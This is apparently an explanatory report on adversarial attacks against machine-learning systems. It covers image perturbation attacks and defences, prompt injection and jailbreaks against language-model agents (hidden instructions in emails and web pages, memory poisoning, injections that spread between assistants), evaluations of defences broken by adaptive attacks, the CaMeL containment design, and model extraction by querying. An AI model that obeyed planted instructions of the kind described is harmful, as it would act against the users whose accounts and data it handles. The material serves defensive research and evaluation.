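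Neural networks aren't linear, but Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2015 that they are close to linear over short distances, which would expose them to the same attack. Others have looked for the cause in the data. An image that fools one network often fools another, sometimes into giving the same wrong label. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an online essay, points out that separately written programs would be unlikely to share a bug. It cites Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who argued that networks rely on faint patterns that do predict the label but that tiny changes can destroy. Networks trained on similar photographs would then learn similar patterns, and the same changes could fool them.

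Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give a geometric explanation for adversarial examples. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. By one measure, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. A set that spreads out in almost every direction passes close to every image, so any photograph of a dog is close to an image that the network classifies as a cat. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had "cat" sets with fewer dimensions, though still far more than real photographs have. A proof for a simplified geometric model supports this correlation, but it doesn't settle which property causes the other.

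### How an attacker finds the change

An attacker with the parameters can calculate the gradient, which shows for every input value whether raising it would increase the model's error, and how fast. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, repeats one step:

δ ← proj_S( δ + α · sign(∇L(f_θ(x + δ), y)) )

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, L the loss and δ the change so far. The step moves every input value by α in the direction that raises the loss, and proj_S then trims back any value that has moved more than ε from the original. When ε is 8/255, researchers often use steps of 2/255. One step of size ε gives the best possible attack on the linear classifier, but a network's gradient changes as the input changes, so the attacker has to recalculate it at each step.

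Some attacks have no fixed limit and look for the smallest change that works. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, minimised

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′),

where x′ is the altered input, ℓ falls as the model gets closer to the answer the attacker wants, and c sets the balance between the two aims. Attackers without the parameters can work on a substitute model, or make random changes and keep the ones that help.

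### Training on attacked examples

The most successful defence is adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked inputs with their correct labels. It is a min-max problem:

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_δ∈S L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

D is the distribution of inputs and labels, E is the average over D, and S is the set of changes the attacker can make, such as changing each value by at most 8/255. The inner maximum is the worst error an attacker can cause on one input. The outer minimum is a search for parameters θ that keep the average of these worst errors low. If S contains only "no change", the formula describes ordinary training.

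The developer attacks each batch of images with projected gradient descent, then updates the model's parameters using the altered images. Aleksander Madry, who attended the 2019 workshop, and colleagues established this method. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that, with the usual ten attack steps, each round of training takes nine times as much compute as it would without the attack.

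Gradient steps find a bad change, but not always the worst one, so this training does not guarantee that the model is robust. Certificates, including those from randomised smoothing, do guarantee robustness within a stated limit. The developer must also choose S in advance, and a model trained against one kind of change may have little protection from another.

### Defences that looked strong until attackers adapted

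Many researchers hoped to avoid this burden by detecting adversarial inputs and rejecting them. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them. One detector was a handwritten-digit classifier trained with an extra class for adversarial inputs. It caught 98.5% of attacks made without knowledge of the detector. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the new network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average change they needed grew only from 2.05 to 2.26. On CIFAR-10, catching 70% of attacks meant also rejecting 40% of unaltered images.

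A similar scheme used a separate network as the detector. Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and the detector into one function with "adversarial" as a possible answer, then ran their usual attack on it, which again worked every time. They found that the most obvious choice of function often made a weak defence look strong.

The next wave of defences interfered with the gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted, all supposedly secure against white-box attacks. Seven worked by making the gradient useless, deliberately or by accident. The models still had adversarial inputs close to ordinary ones, but the usual attack couldn't find them.

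Athalye and colleagues found a way around each obstacle. Some defences cleaned up the image with an operation that has no usable gradient. The cleaned image is nearly the same as the original, so the attacker can run the operation normally but treat it as making no change when calculating the gradient. When a defence altered the image at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. A few defences ran the input through a long series of calculations in which the gradient shrank to nothing or exploded, and the attacker rewrites the problem to skip the series. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven defences and to 5% and 9% for two more, while the last kept 55%. Madry's adversarial training, which does not hide the gradient, kept 47% on CIFAR-10.

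The team also listed signs that a test of a defence has gone wrong. One is that black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, since a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Others are that one large step beats many small ones, that random guessing finds adversarial inputs that gradient-based attacks missed, or that an attacker with no limit on the change still fails on some images. An unlimited attacker could replace the whole picture, so a failure must be the fault of the attack. Software can now run some of these checks. *Auto-ART* (2026), for example, screens models for hidden gradients before testing them in full, and measures changes to inputs in several ways.

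Researchers kept making the mistake after this warning. Three defences on RobustBench from 2019 and 2020 have robust accuracies of 0.28%, 0.26% and 0%. The leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning. Three of the attacks use gradients, and the fourth, Square Attack, only tries changes to the input and observes the output. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack as a response to a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues, who also asked for adaptive attacks.

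A fixed test can't replace attacks designed for a particular defence. MeanSparse, a defence on the RobustBench leaderboard, scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, a fixed test, but 73.10% against an attack that allowed for its design. Another defence fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. RobustBench therefore accepts outside attacks and ranks each model by the lowest accuracy anyone has found. That figure is an upper bound on the model's true accuracy under attack, because someone may find a better attack later.

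### Inputs unlike the training data

Another goal of the 2020 agenda was to develop models that detect inputs and conditions outside their training. According to the report in Vanderbilt University's file, systems typically miss suspicious inputs that any person would recognise as odd. The simplest remedy is for the model to report low confidence and pass the case to a human.

A confidence threshold is a weak defense against an attacker. For every class they tried, Salvatore and colleagues could produce noise that a network assigned to that class with over 90% confidence. They repeated the experiment with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. They found that the images that strongly matched a string of random letters were as varied as those that strongly matched "a photo of a bedroom".

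Detectors can also examine a model's internal signals or the statistics of the image, as did several of the ten that Carlini and Wagner broke. These detectors might still help with natural conditions such as sleet, which don't adapt to evade detection. Developers should therefore report separately how often a system detects unfamiliar inputs that occur naturally and how often it detects inputs designed to look normal.

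False alarms limit both uses. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 70% of attacks but also flags 40% of benign inputs, as on CIFAR-10. Out of a million inputs, it would catch 700 attacks and raise nearly 400,000 false alarms, too many to review by hand.

### Robust accuracy today

For each of three standard benchmarks, the table gives the best known robust accuracy and the same model's accuracy on unaltered images. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) and the others from RobustBench.

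| Benchmark | Largest change per colour value | Robust accuracy | Normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

The ImageNet figure is probably somewhat high. It comes from testing a MeanSparse model with AutoAttack alone, and MeanSparse models lost two to three points on both CIFAR benchmarks when researchers adapted their attacks.

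On CIFAR-10, the 2018 model by Madry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The record reached 65.87% in 2020, 71.07% in 2023 and 73.71% in 2024. Most of the recent leading models trained on tens or hundreds of millions of synthetic images. Bunzel found in July 2026 that the leaderboard's newest model was from 2024. Even the best normal accuracies in the table are below those of ordinary models.

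### What more computing power would buy

Bartoldson and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, set the 2024 record and asked how far the same approach could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. For images of perfect quality, the results fitted the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. E stays, and it corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

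Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which the team estimated would keep 25,000 of the best chips then available busy for 3,000 years. Their record model used a little over 10²¹. They concluded that more efficient training methods and better network designs would help more than scale. Laboratories and universities could work on either without a billionfold increase in computing power, so public research money is better spent there than on larger training runs.

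The predicted ceiling of 90% apparently arises because attacks on a robust model have to change what the picture shows. The team asked three people and GPT-4 to label the 2,629 attacked images that their best model got wrong. They judged 727 invalid, because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or had drawn a convincing example of another class. If people labelled all the other images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. This is a rough estimate because all three people belonged to the research team.

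Removing the invalid images raises the model's score to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. The gap stays at about 17 points, so flaws in the benchmark don't explain why models do worse than people.

Scale seems to help more against changes that are not optimised to fool the model. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* tested models with random noise, masks, image corruptions and style changes. A model ten times larger failed about 13.4 percentage points less often, while ten times as much training data made a difference of only about 3.2 points. None of these tests used gradients, so they provide little evidence about robustness to a determined attacker.

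### Road signs, cameras and other sensors

The workshop participants wanted defences against attacks feasible in the physical world, and named self-driving cars and malware detection as the most exposed uses. An attacker in the physical world can't set the value of each pixel. A sticker on a road sign looks different depending on distance, angle and light, and the printer and camera both distort its colours.

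The attacker can allow for this by searching for one change that works on average over many simulated views:

max_δ E_t∼T [ L(f_θ(t(x + δ)), y) ]

Each t is a random combination of angle, distance and lighting. Averaging over t is the same method that Athalye and colleagues used against randomised defences. Athalye and other researchers had earlier used it to 3D-print a turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle from most angles. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. The stickers were visible but looked like ordinary vandalism, and the classifier misread the sign in 84.8% of the frames.

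These experiments fooled a classifier working alone. A car also compares successive frames, may know from its map that a junction is coming, and has other sensors. Lidar measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses, so an attacker can fire pulses at the car and create points where there is no object. Aim, timing and laser power limit this attack, and a bound on pixel values doesn't describe those limits. Combining sensors, as the 2020 report suggested, should make the attacker's task harder, since stickers that fool a camera don't affect lidar, which takes a separate attack with laser pulses. How much harder depends on how the car resolves disagreements between sensors. If it brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker can stop it by fooling just one.

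An attacker may be able to make a system fail through unusual behavior alone, without touching the sensors or the signs. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated race between two trained programs in which one learned to fall down in unusual ways, and the other malfunctioned and never finished.

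### Malware that must still run

For malware, the size of a change matters much less than whether the program still works. Changing one byte at random is likely to break the program, but the malware author can double the size of the file without causing problems.

Many detectors reduce a program to a list of measurements instead of reading it directly, as the PDF detector in the TrojAI programme did. If the gradient shows that a higher page count would make a file look safer, an attacker can add blank pages. Other measurements may be impossible to change without changing the rest, so attackers often work by trial and error. They collect edits known not to break the program, such as adding unused code or text, then apply one, check the detector's score, and keep the edit if the score improved.

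Most of these edits add material to a program, so one defence is to build a detector whose score can't be lowered by additions. Suppose a detector adds 3 points if a program encrypts the user's files, subtracts 1 for each well-known software library it includes, and raises an alarm at 2 points. A malware author can evade it by including two libraries that the program never uses. If the detector could only add points, this would fail however much the attacker knew about it. But the detector then couldn't take into account signs that a program is harmless, so it would raise more false alarms on software such as backup tools that encrypt files.

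Shipp and colleagues, a group from US defence and intelligence bodies, reported that most defences that do well in computer vision and spam filtering have "limited success in network defense applications". They named DARPA's GARD programme among the efforts then under way to find better ones. They also noted that an attacker may want to cause false alarms, because the owner of a detector that blocks enough legitimate traffic may turn it off.

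### The dispute over realism

Critics say real attackers rarely compute gradients, because most don't have the model's parameters and they have easier options. A vandal can pull down a stop sign, and a fraudster can lie about income. Hardly any attacker has to start from a given photograph and keep every pixel within 8/255 of its original value, so a defence could pass the benchmark without preventing any real crime. The workshop participants themselves warned that studying a model without the constraints of its application "may result in overly pessimistic assessments". Shipp and colleagues wrote that nobody had quantified how success in laboratory attacks relates to real-world risk.

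The benchmark's limit on change is also a poor measure of what people notice. It permits the 727 images that people could no longer recognise but forbids shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel, which nobody would notice but which can change many pixel values by more than 8/255.

Defenders of the benchmarks reply that small changes are the simplest case. The attacker's options are few and exactly defined, the images are tiny, and the model has to distinguish only ten classes. If a defence fails here, there is little reason to trust it against an attacker with more freedom. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that the lack of a strong defence even for CIFAR-10 suggests that protecting much larger models may be impractical. Defining the attacker's options precisely also made it possible to expose the failed defences of 2017 and 2018, since a vague promise of security would have been much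 harder to refute. RobustBench lists benefits beyond the benchmark, including models that are easier to interpret and that resist some changes they weren't trained on.

The reply justifies the benchmark as a minimum requirement. It doesn't show that raising CIFAR-10 accuracy from 74% to 80% would make a car or a virus scanner safer, and a funder who wants that result has to pay for different tests. For a road sign, testers would limit the size and placement of a sticker and count how often the whole car responds wrongly. For malware, they would allow any edit that leaves the program working and count how many attempts an attacker needs to evade the scanner.

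## Adversarial inputs to language models and AI agents

Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and two sentences with no words in common can mean the same thing. Text therefore has no counterpart to the limit of 8/255 that separates small changes to an image from large ones. In the adversarial training formula, the set S of possible changes would have to include almost any document a person could write. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different sequences of just 20 tokens.

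Gradients help attackers less with text than with images, because a word can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel can. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard gradient attack that sends the model 512 queries in each of 500 steps to find a string of only 20 tokens. Skilled people working by trial and error routinely do better than such software at attacking language models, whereas simple programs beat people at attacking image classifiers.

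### Instructions and data in one text

Markers in a language model's input show where the developer's instructions end and an email or web page begins, but the model has only learned from examples to treat the parts differently, and nothing forces it to do so. Programmers largely solved SQL injection, a similar problem in databases, by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Separating the two is harder with a language model because users often want it to act on what it reads. Someone who asks an assistant to "send my manager whatever she asks for in this email" wants it to follow the manager's instructions but not those of a stranger quoted in the email.

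### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Jailbreaks and prompt injections call for different defences because a jailbreak comes from the user and a prompt injection comes from a third party. In a jailbreak, the attacker writes the whole request, so the system has no legitimate instruction to follow and must judge whether the request is acceptable. In a prompt injection, the user's request is legitimate, so software can restrict the agent to actions that serve that request.

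Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) uses the example of a person who asks an agent to summarise the latest emails. Suppose one of them is a newsletter from a garden shop, with a line in white type on a white background asking AI software to mention that tulips are on sale. The user can't see the line, but the agent's software extracts the email's text regardless of colour and adds it to the model's input. The model may then treat the line as part of its task and end the summary by mentioning the tulips. This does little harm, but the shop has added a sentence to the agent's answer without the user's knowledge. If the agent can also send emails, a stranger could exploit the same weakness to send some from the user's account.

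Attackers already target AI agents through public websites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Agents that keep notes between sessions face a further risk, because an instruction planted in those notes can take effect long after the agent has closed the web page. Different research teams published four attacks within ten days in July 2026, including one that poisoned agent memory. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) attributes all four to the same flaw.

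### Twelve defences and attackers who adapted

Developers of language-model defences usually test them on a fixed collection of known attacks, or with general attack software and a small computing budget. This repeats the mistake that led to the broken image defences of 2017 and 2018. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attacks chosen for each one. They followed the original papers' test procedures and added some benchmarks.

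Their automated attack software repeatedly proposes candidate texts, scores how close each comes to the attacker's goal, and uses the best ones to improve the next proposals. In one version, a language model writes the candidates and learns from the scores through reinforcement learning. Another version works like a genetic algorithm, with a language model altering successful texts to produce new candidates. The team also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand.

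| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to focus on it | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a computer-optimised prompt that discourages harmful answers | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
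| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injections when it acts as an agent | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter out suspicious text | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a secret test task | Bypassed in every case |
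| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Most of these defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero. For example, MetaSecAlign's was 2% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, chat and banking tasks from ETH Zurich. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching.

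The new tests gave attackers the advantage of large computing budgets, and in the filter tests the attack software also had access to the filter's confidence score, which a company could keep secret. However, the human participants had only limited feedback and still broke every defence they faced. On one selected set of scenarios, they collectively succeeded in every one, while the search software succeeded in 69%. Most companies will face weaker attackers than hundreds of people working on one target, but once someone finds a text that works, others can easily copy it.

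Because the defences went through different tests, the table doesn't rank them. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

### Hijacking tests and public competitions

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* defines agent hijacking as prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. CAISI tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on a random set of office tasks and tested them on other tasks of the same type. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the simulated travel, chat and banking settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the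 victim's system.

CAISI also added more dangerous goals to AgentDojo, such as running a program from an untrusted address or copying all of a user's cloud files, and often got the agent to carry them out. In another test, it repeated attacks with five different goals. On average, they succeeded 57% of the time on the first attempt and 80% of the time within 25 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, almost all the attacks would have succeeded within 25 attempts. The 80% rate suggests that some goals remained hard to achieve however often the attacker tried, so an average can hide large differences in risk. CAISI recommends reporting results for each goal separately, because sending a harmless email and running malicious code shouldn't count equally.

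Public competitions test many more ideas for attacks than one team can. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and caused more than 62,000 policy violations. Indirect prompt injections had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks by the user. For prohibited actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. When the researchers reran a selection of the attacks, most models failed on nearly every targeted behaviour within ten attempts.

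A later contest covered only indirect injections and challenged participants to hide the attack from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two contests had different rules and scenarios, so the lower success rates in the later one don't prove that models improved.

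Even a 0.5% attack success rate can be too high for a system that attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more capable models were not consistently more robust, so a buyer can't assume that the most capable model is the safest. Attacks that worked on strong models also transferred to weaker ones, but attacks on weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. Gray Swan, the company that ran the contest, tried 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models. Those that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

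### Results from AI developers in 2026

Some developers now publish their own measurements of prompt injection in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave separate results for different uses. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

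Later models resisted attacks better. In Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5, according to The Decoder. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1, from September, is the company's most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra resists such attacks much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

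Zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a real success rate of up to 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level, if the scenarios are a random sample of attacks. Real attackers don't choose at random. *Defending Your Agents Against Adversarial Trajectory Guidance (And Other Gnarly Things)* (fatherlinux, 2026) describes attacks on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that researchers reported in August. The user had only asked for a summary of a website, but the researchers reported success rates of 60% to 80% in getting Claude Code to run their code while it used Opus 5. These attacks used a new method and targeted a different product from the browser tests, so both results can be correct.

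### Training and classifiers

Developers can train models to resist attacks, much as they do with image classifiers. They show the model emails or web pages with planted instructions and reward it for completing the user's task rather than following those instructions. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind researchers continuously run adaptive attacks against Gemini and use the results to harden it. OpenAI retrained the model in its Atlas browser agent after internal tests found a new class of injections, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025).

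Developers have to keep changing the attacks they use in training. StruQ and MetaSecAlign trained models on attacks prepared in advance, and those models failed against new attacks. With images, training gave lasting robustness only when the developer searched for new attacks at every training step. Doing the same with text takes much longer because each search is slow.

Classifiers are separate models that check the main model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic published detailed measurements for one such system, Constitutional Classifiers, in early 2025. Its staff wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, with a focus on chemical weapons, and used a language model to generate many example prompts and answers from the list. They trained two classifiers on these examples. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the main model generates it and can stop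 it before it is complete.

Anthropic tested its classifier system on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean about 3,800 more refusals a day for a service handling a million requests daily. Running the model took 23.7% more computing. In a public test, 4 of 339 participants got past all eight levels within a week. In January 2026, Anthropic described a version that needs less computing because it makes a quick check of every conversation and sends only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. This version refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

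Developers still have to trade off missed attacks against false alarms. Fable 5.1, the general-use version of Mythos 5.1, has classifiers against cybersecurity misuse. Anthropic set them with a wider safety margin because the model is more capable in that area, and acknowledges that they will block some harmless requests. They cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch, but more than Opus 5's.

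People can also disagree about whether a jailbreak has succeeded. When a researcher claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's classifiers, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources, as SecurityWeek reports. The number of successful jailbreaks therefore depends on how useful an answer must be to qualify as a success.

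Classifiers work better against jailbreaks than against prompt injections. They can recognise a detailed answer about making a chemical weapon by its subject, but a planted instruction may look like routine office business. Nasr and colleagues found that filters could not catch many such instructions without also flagging far more harmless text.

### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

Another approach is to accept that a model will sometimes obey planted instructions and to limit the harm when it does. The simplest method is to withhold permissions. An email assistant can leak secrets to a stranger if it can read private messages, read messages from strangers and send data out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of these abilities prevents the leak, though it also makes the assistant less useful.

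CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, lets an agent keep all three abilities but controls how information moves between them. It uses two language models, an arrangement that Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends CaMeL.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a meeting agenda to Bob, whose address is somewhere in the user's emails. A "privileged" model reads this request but never the emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the emails, finds Bob's address and sends the agenda there. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, then runs the program.

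To find the address, the interpreter passes the emails to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools and must return its answer in a fixed format, in this case an email address. The interpreter stores the answer with labels that record where it came from and who may read it. Before the program uses any tool, a policy written by the developer checks the tool, its input and the labels, and allows or blocks its use.

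Labels also carry over when the program combines pieces of data. Nikolaou and colleagues rank sources from most to least trusted, with fixed values in the program first, then the user's input, then data from outside tools and finally the quarantined model's answers. A value z made from x and y gets the less trusted of their two ranks:

rank(z) = max(rank(x), rank(y)),

where a higher number means less trust. If the agent adds a date from a stranger's email to a sentence by the user, the result counts as untrusted.

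Suppose one of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward all the user's files. The privileged model never reads it, so the program has no step that forwards files. The quarantined model reads it and may follow it, but can only return an email address. It might return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and then the policy has to prevent the harm. If the agenda's label allows only the people invited to the meeting to read it, the interpreter will not send it to anyone else.

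CaMeL thus guarantees that untrusted text, however persuasive, can't add steps to the plan, and that data can't go where the policies forbid, as long as the interpreter works correctly and the labels and policies are right. If the policy lets the agenda go to any address, the attacker can still receive it. CaMeL also doesn't guarantee that what the agent tells the user is true. The remark about tulips could still appear in a summary, because showing text to the user doesn't break any rule about where data may go.

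The main drawback is that the privileged model must write the plan before the system reads the data. It can't handle a request such as "do everything on the list in Anna's email", because the steps depend on the list. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that an agent completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. Policies can also block legitimate actions. The agent can ask the user to approve these, but people who receive many such requests tend to approve them without looking.

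CaMeL checks each action only when the program reaches it, so an agent can do hours of expensive work before a policy blocks the last step. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan first. It converts the program into a map of every state it can reach, including both sides of each branch, and software called a model checker searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. One example concerns an agent that helps a company respond to cyberattacks and may disconnect a computer only with approval:

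AG(isolated → approved),

where AG means "in every state on every path". If the checker finds a violation, the privileged model receives a description of it and tries to repair the plan. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about what must happen eventually, such as that the agent must resolve or escalate every incident before it finishes. CaMeL's policies can't naturally express such rules because each looks at a single action. However, CaMeLoT assumes that a loop may run any number of times, so it can reject plans that are in fact safe.

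*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the choice of Python also makes it hard to analyse a plan in advance and prove where information can flow, because of features such as variables that can change type while a program runs.

### Manipulation that spreads between agents

Agents increasingly read text written by other agents, so planted instructions can spread between them. In 2024 Stav Cohen and colleagues demonstrated this with an instruction that made email assistants copy it into outgoing messages, where the recipients' assistants would read it.

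Such an attack spreads widely only if each affected assistant affects more than one other on average, as in an epidemic, a comparison fatherlinux has also made. Suppose each affected assistant writes to 20 others that have not yet seen the instruction. If 10% of them obey it, each assistant affects two more on average, and the tenth round adds about 1,000. If only 4% obey, each affects 0.8 on average, and the outbreak dies out after reaching about five assistants in total. A defence that stops most injections can therefore prevent a large outbreak, even though it can't protect every user. The danger is greater if most people's assistants run on similar models, because an attack that works on one will probably work on many.

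CaMeL's labels would help only if agents sent them with their messages. If one agent sends another plain text, the second can't tell which parts came from the first agent's user and which from a stranger's web page. It could treat the whole message as untrusted, but then the agents could ask very little of each other. Agents could instead use a common format for labels, with signatures so that a hijacked agent can't forge another agent's labels, though it could still put false labels on its own messages. The research challenges in DARPA's AI Forge programme include multi-agent systems and adaptive adversaries.

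### Containment or elimination

Many security specialists think developers can contain prompt injection but not eliminate it. Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes software security guidance, called it an "unresolved problem" of generative AI's architecture (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) says it isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". OpenAI said in December 2025 that the threat was unlikely to disappear soon. Google's and OpenAI's admissions carry some weight because companies that sell agents would benefit from announcing a solution.

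The best argument that these attacks can't be eliminated is that an attacker can closely imitate a legitimate instruction. Whether an agent should follow an instruction depends on what the user wants, who wrote the instruction and what the agent has been doing, however good the model is. People face the same problem with fraudulent emails, and experience has made them more careful but not immune. Still, nobody has proved that elimination is impossible, and attack success rates have fallen considerably on some tests.

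CaMeL shows that the pessimistic view is too broad. When an agent can settle its plan in advance, the design eliminates attacks that add steps to the plan, even if the model itself is no more robust. The view is much more plausible for agents that must read before deciding what to do, such as one that researches a question on the web or repairs software from a stranger's bug report. For these agents, public research could look for ways to let untrusted text influence a plan while strictly limiting the actions it can trigger. AgentDojo's tasks are short, so CaMeL would probably reduce performance on such work by more than the seven percentage points lost there.

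## Reconnaissance: copying or mapping a model by querying it

In reconnaissance, an attacker collects many of a model's answers and uses them to learn its "internal decision logic or knowledge bases", in the words of the detailed 2020 report, and sometimes its training data. The attacks described so far succeed when a model does something its operator doesn't want, but reconnaissance can work even when most of the answers are good.

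A competitor may want a copy of the model because the original was expensive to build. A criminal may only want to find harmful inputs that the model lets through, or to have a copy on which to prepare an attack in private. The competitor's copy has to work on many inputs, but a single harmful input that gets through can be enough for the criminal. Recovering training data is mainly a privacy problem and calls for different defenses.

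### Finding what a detector lets through

Wenke Lee of Georgia Tech described a low-effort form of reconnaissance at a 2019 workshop, according to the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019). An attacker sends test packets through a network detector and notes which ones arrive. The attacker then infers what traffic the detector treats as normal and adds noise to the real attack until it resembles that traffic.

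Suppose a detector blocks any connection that sends out more than a secret number of megabytes per hour, somewhere between 0 and 1,024. The attacker first sends 512 megabytes of harmless data. If the data gets through, the attacker tries 768 next, and if not, 256. After ten tests, the attacker knows the limit to within one megabyte and can send stolen files out at a rate just below it.

Most detectors combine many measurements, so an attacker needs more tests to map them. But the attacker needs to find only one combination that passes, and the tests are hard to recognise because they contain nothing harmful. The owner could record suspicious traffic instead of blocking it, which would give the attacker no information, but real attacks would then also reach their target.

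### Solving a small model exactly

Suppose the bank's loan model has 20 inputs and returns a probability of repayment p. It is a logistic model, so

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀,

and its only secrets are the 20 weights and the constant b. Every answer gives the attacker one linear equation with 21 unknowns, so 21 well-chosen queries reveal the whole model.

It is easiest to start by setting all inputs to zero. If the model returns 20%, then b = ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. The attacker next sets the first input to 1 and leaves the others at zero. If the model now returns 30%, then w₁ + b = ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85, so w₁ is 0.54. Repeating this for the other 19 inputs gives their weights. If the bank's form doesn't accept zeros, any 21 applications that give independent equations also work.

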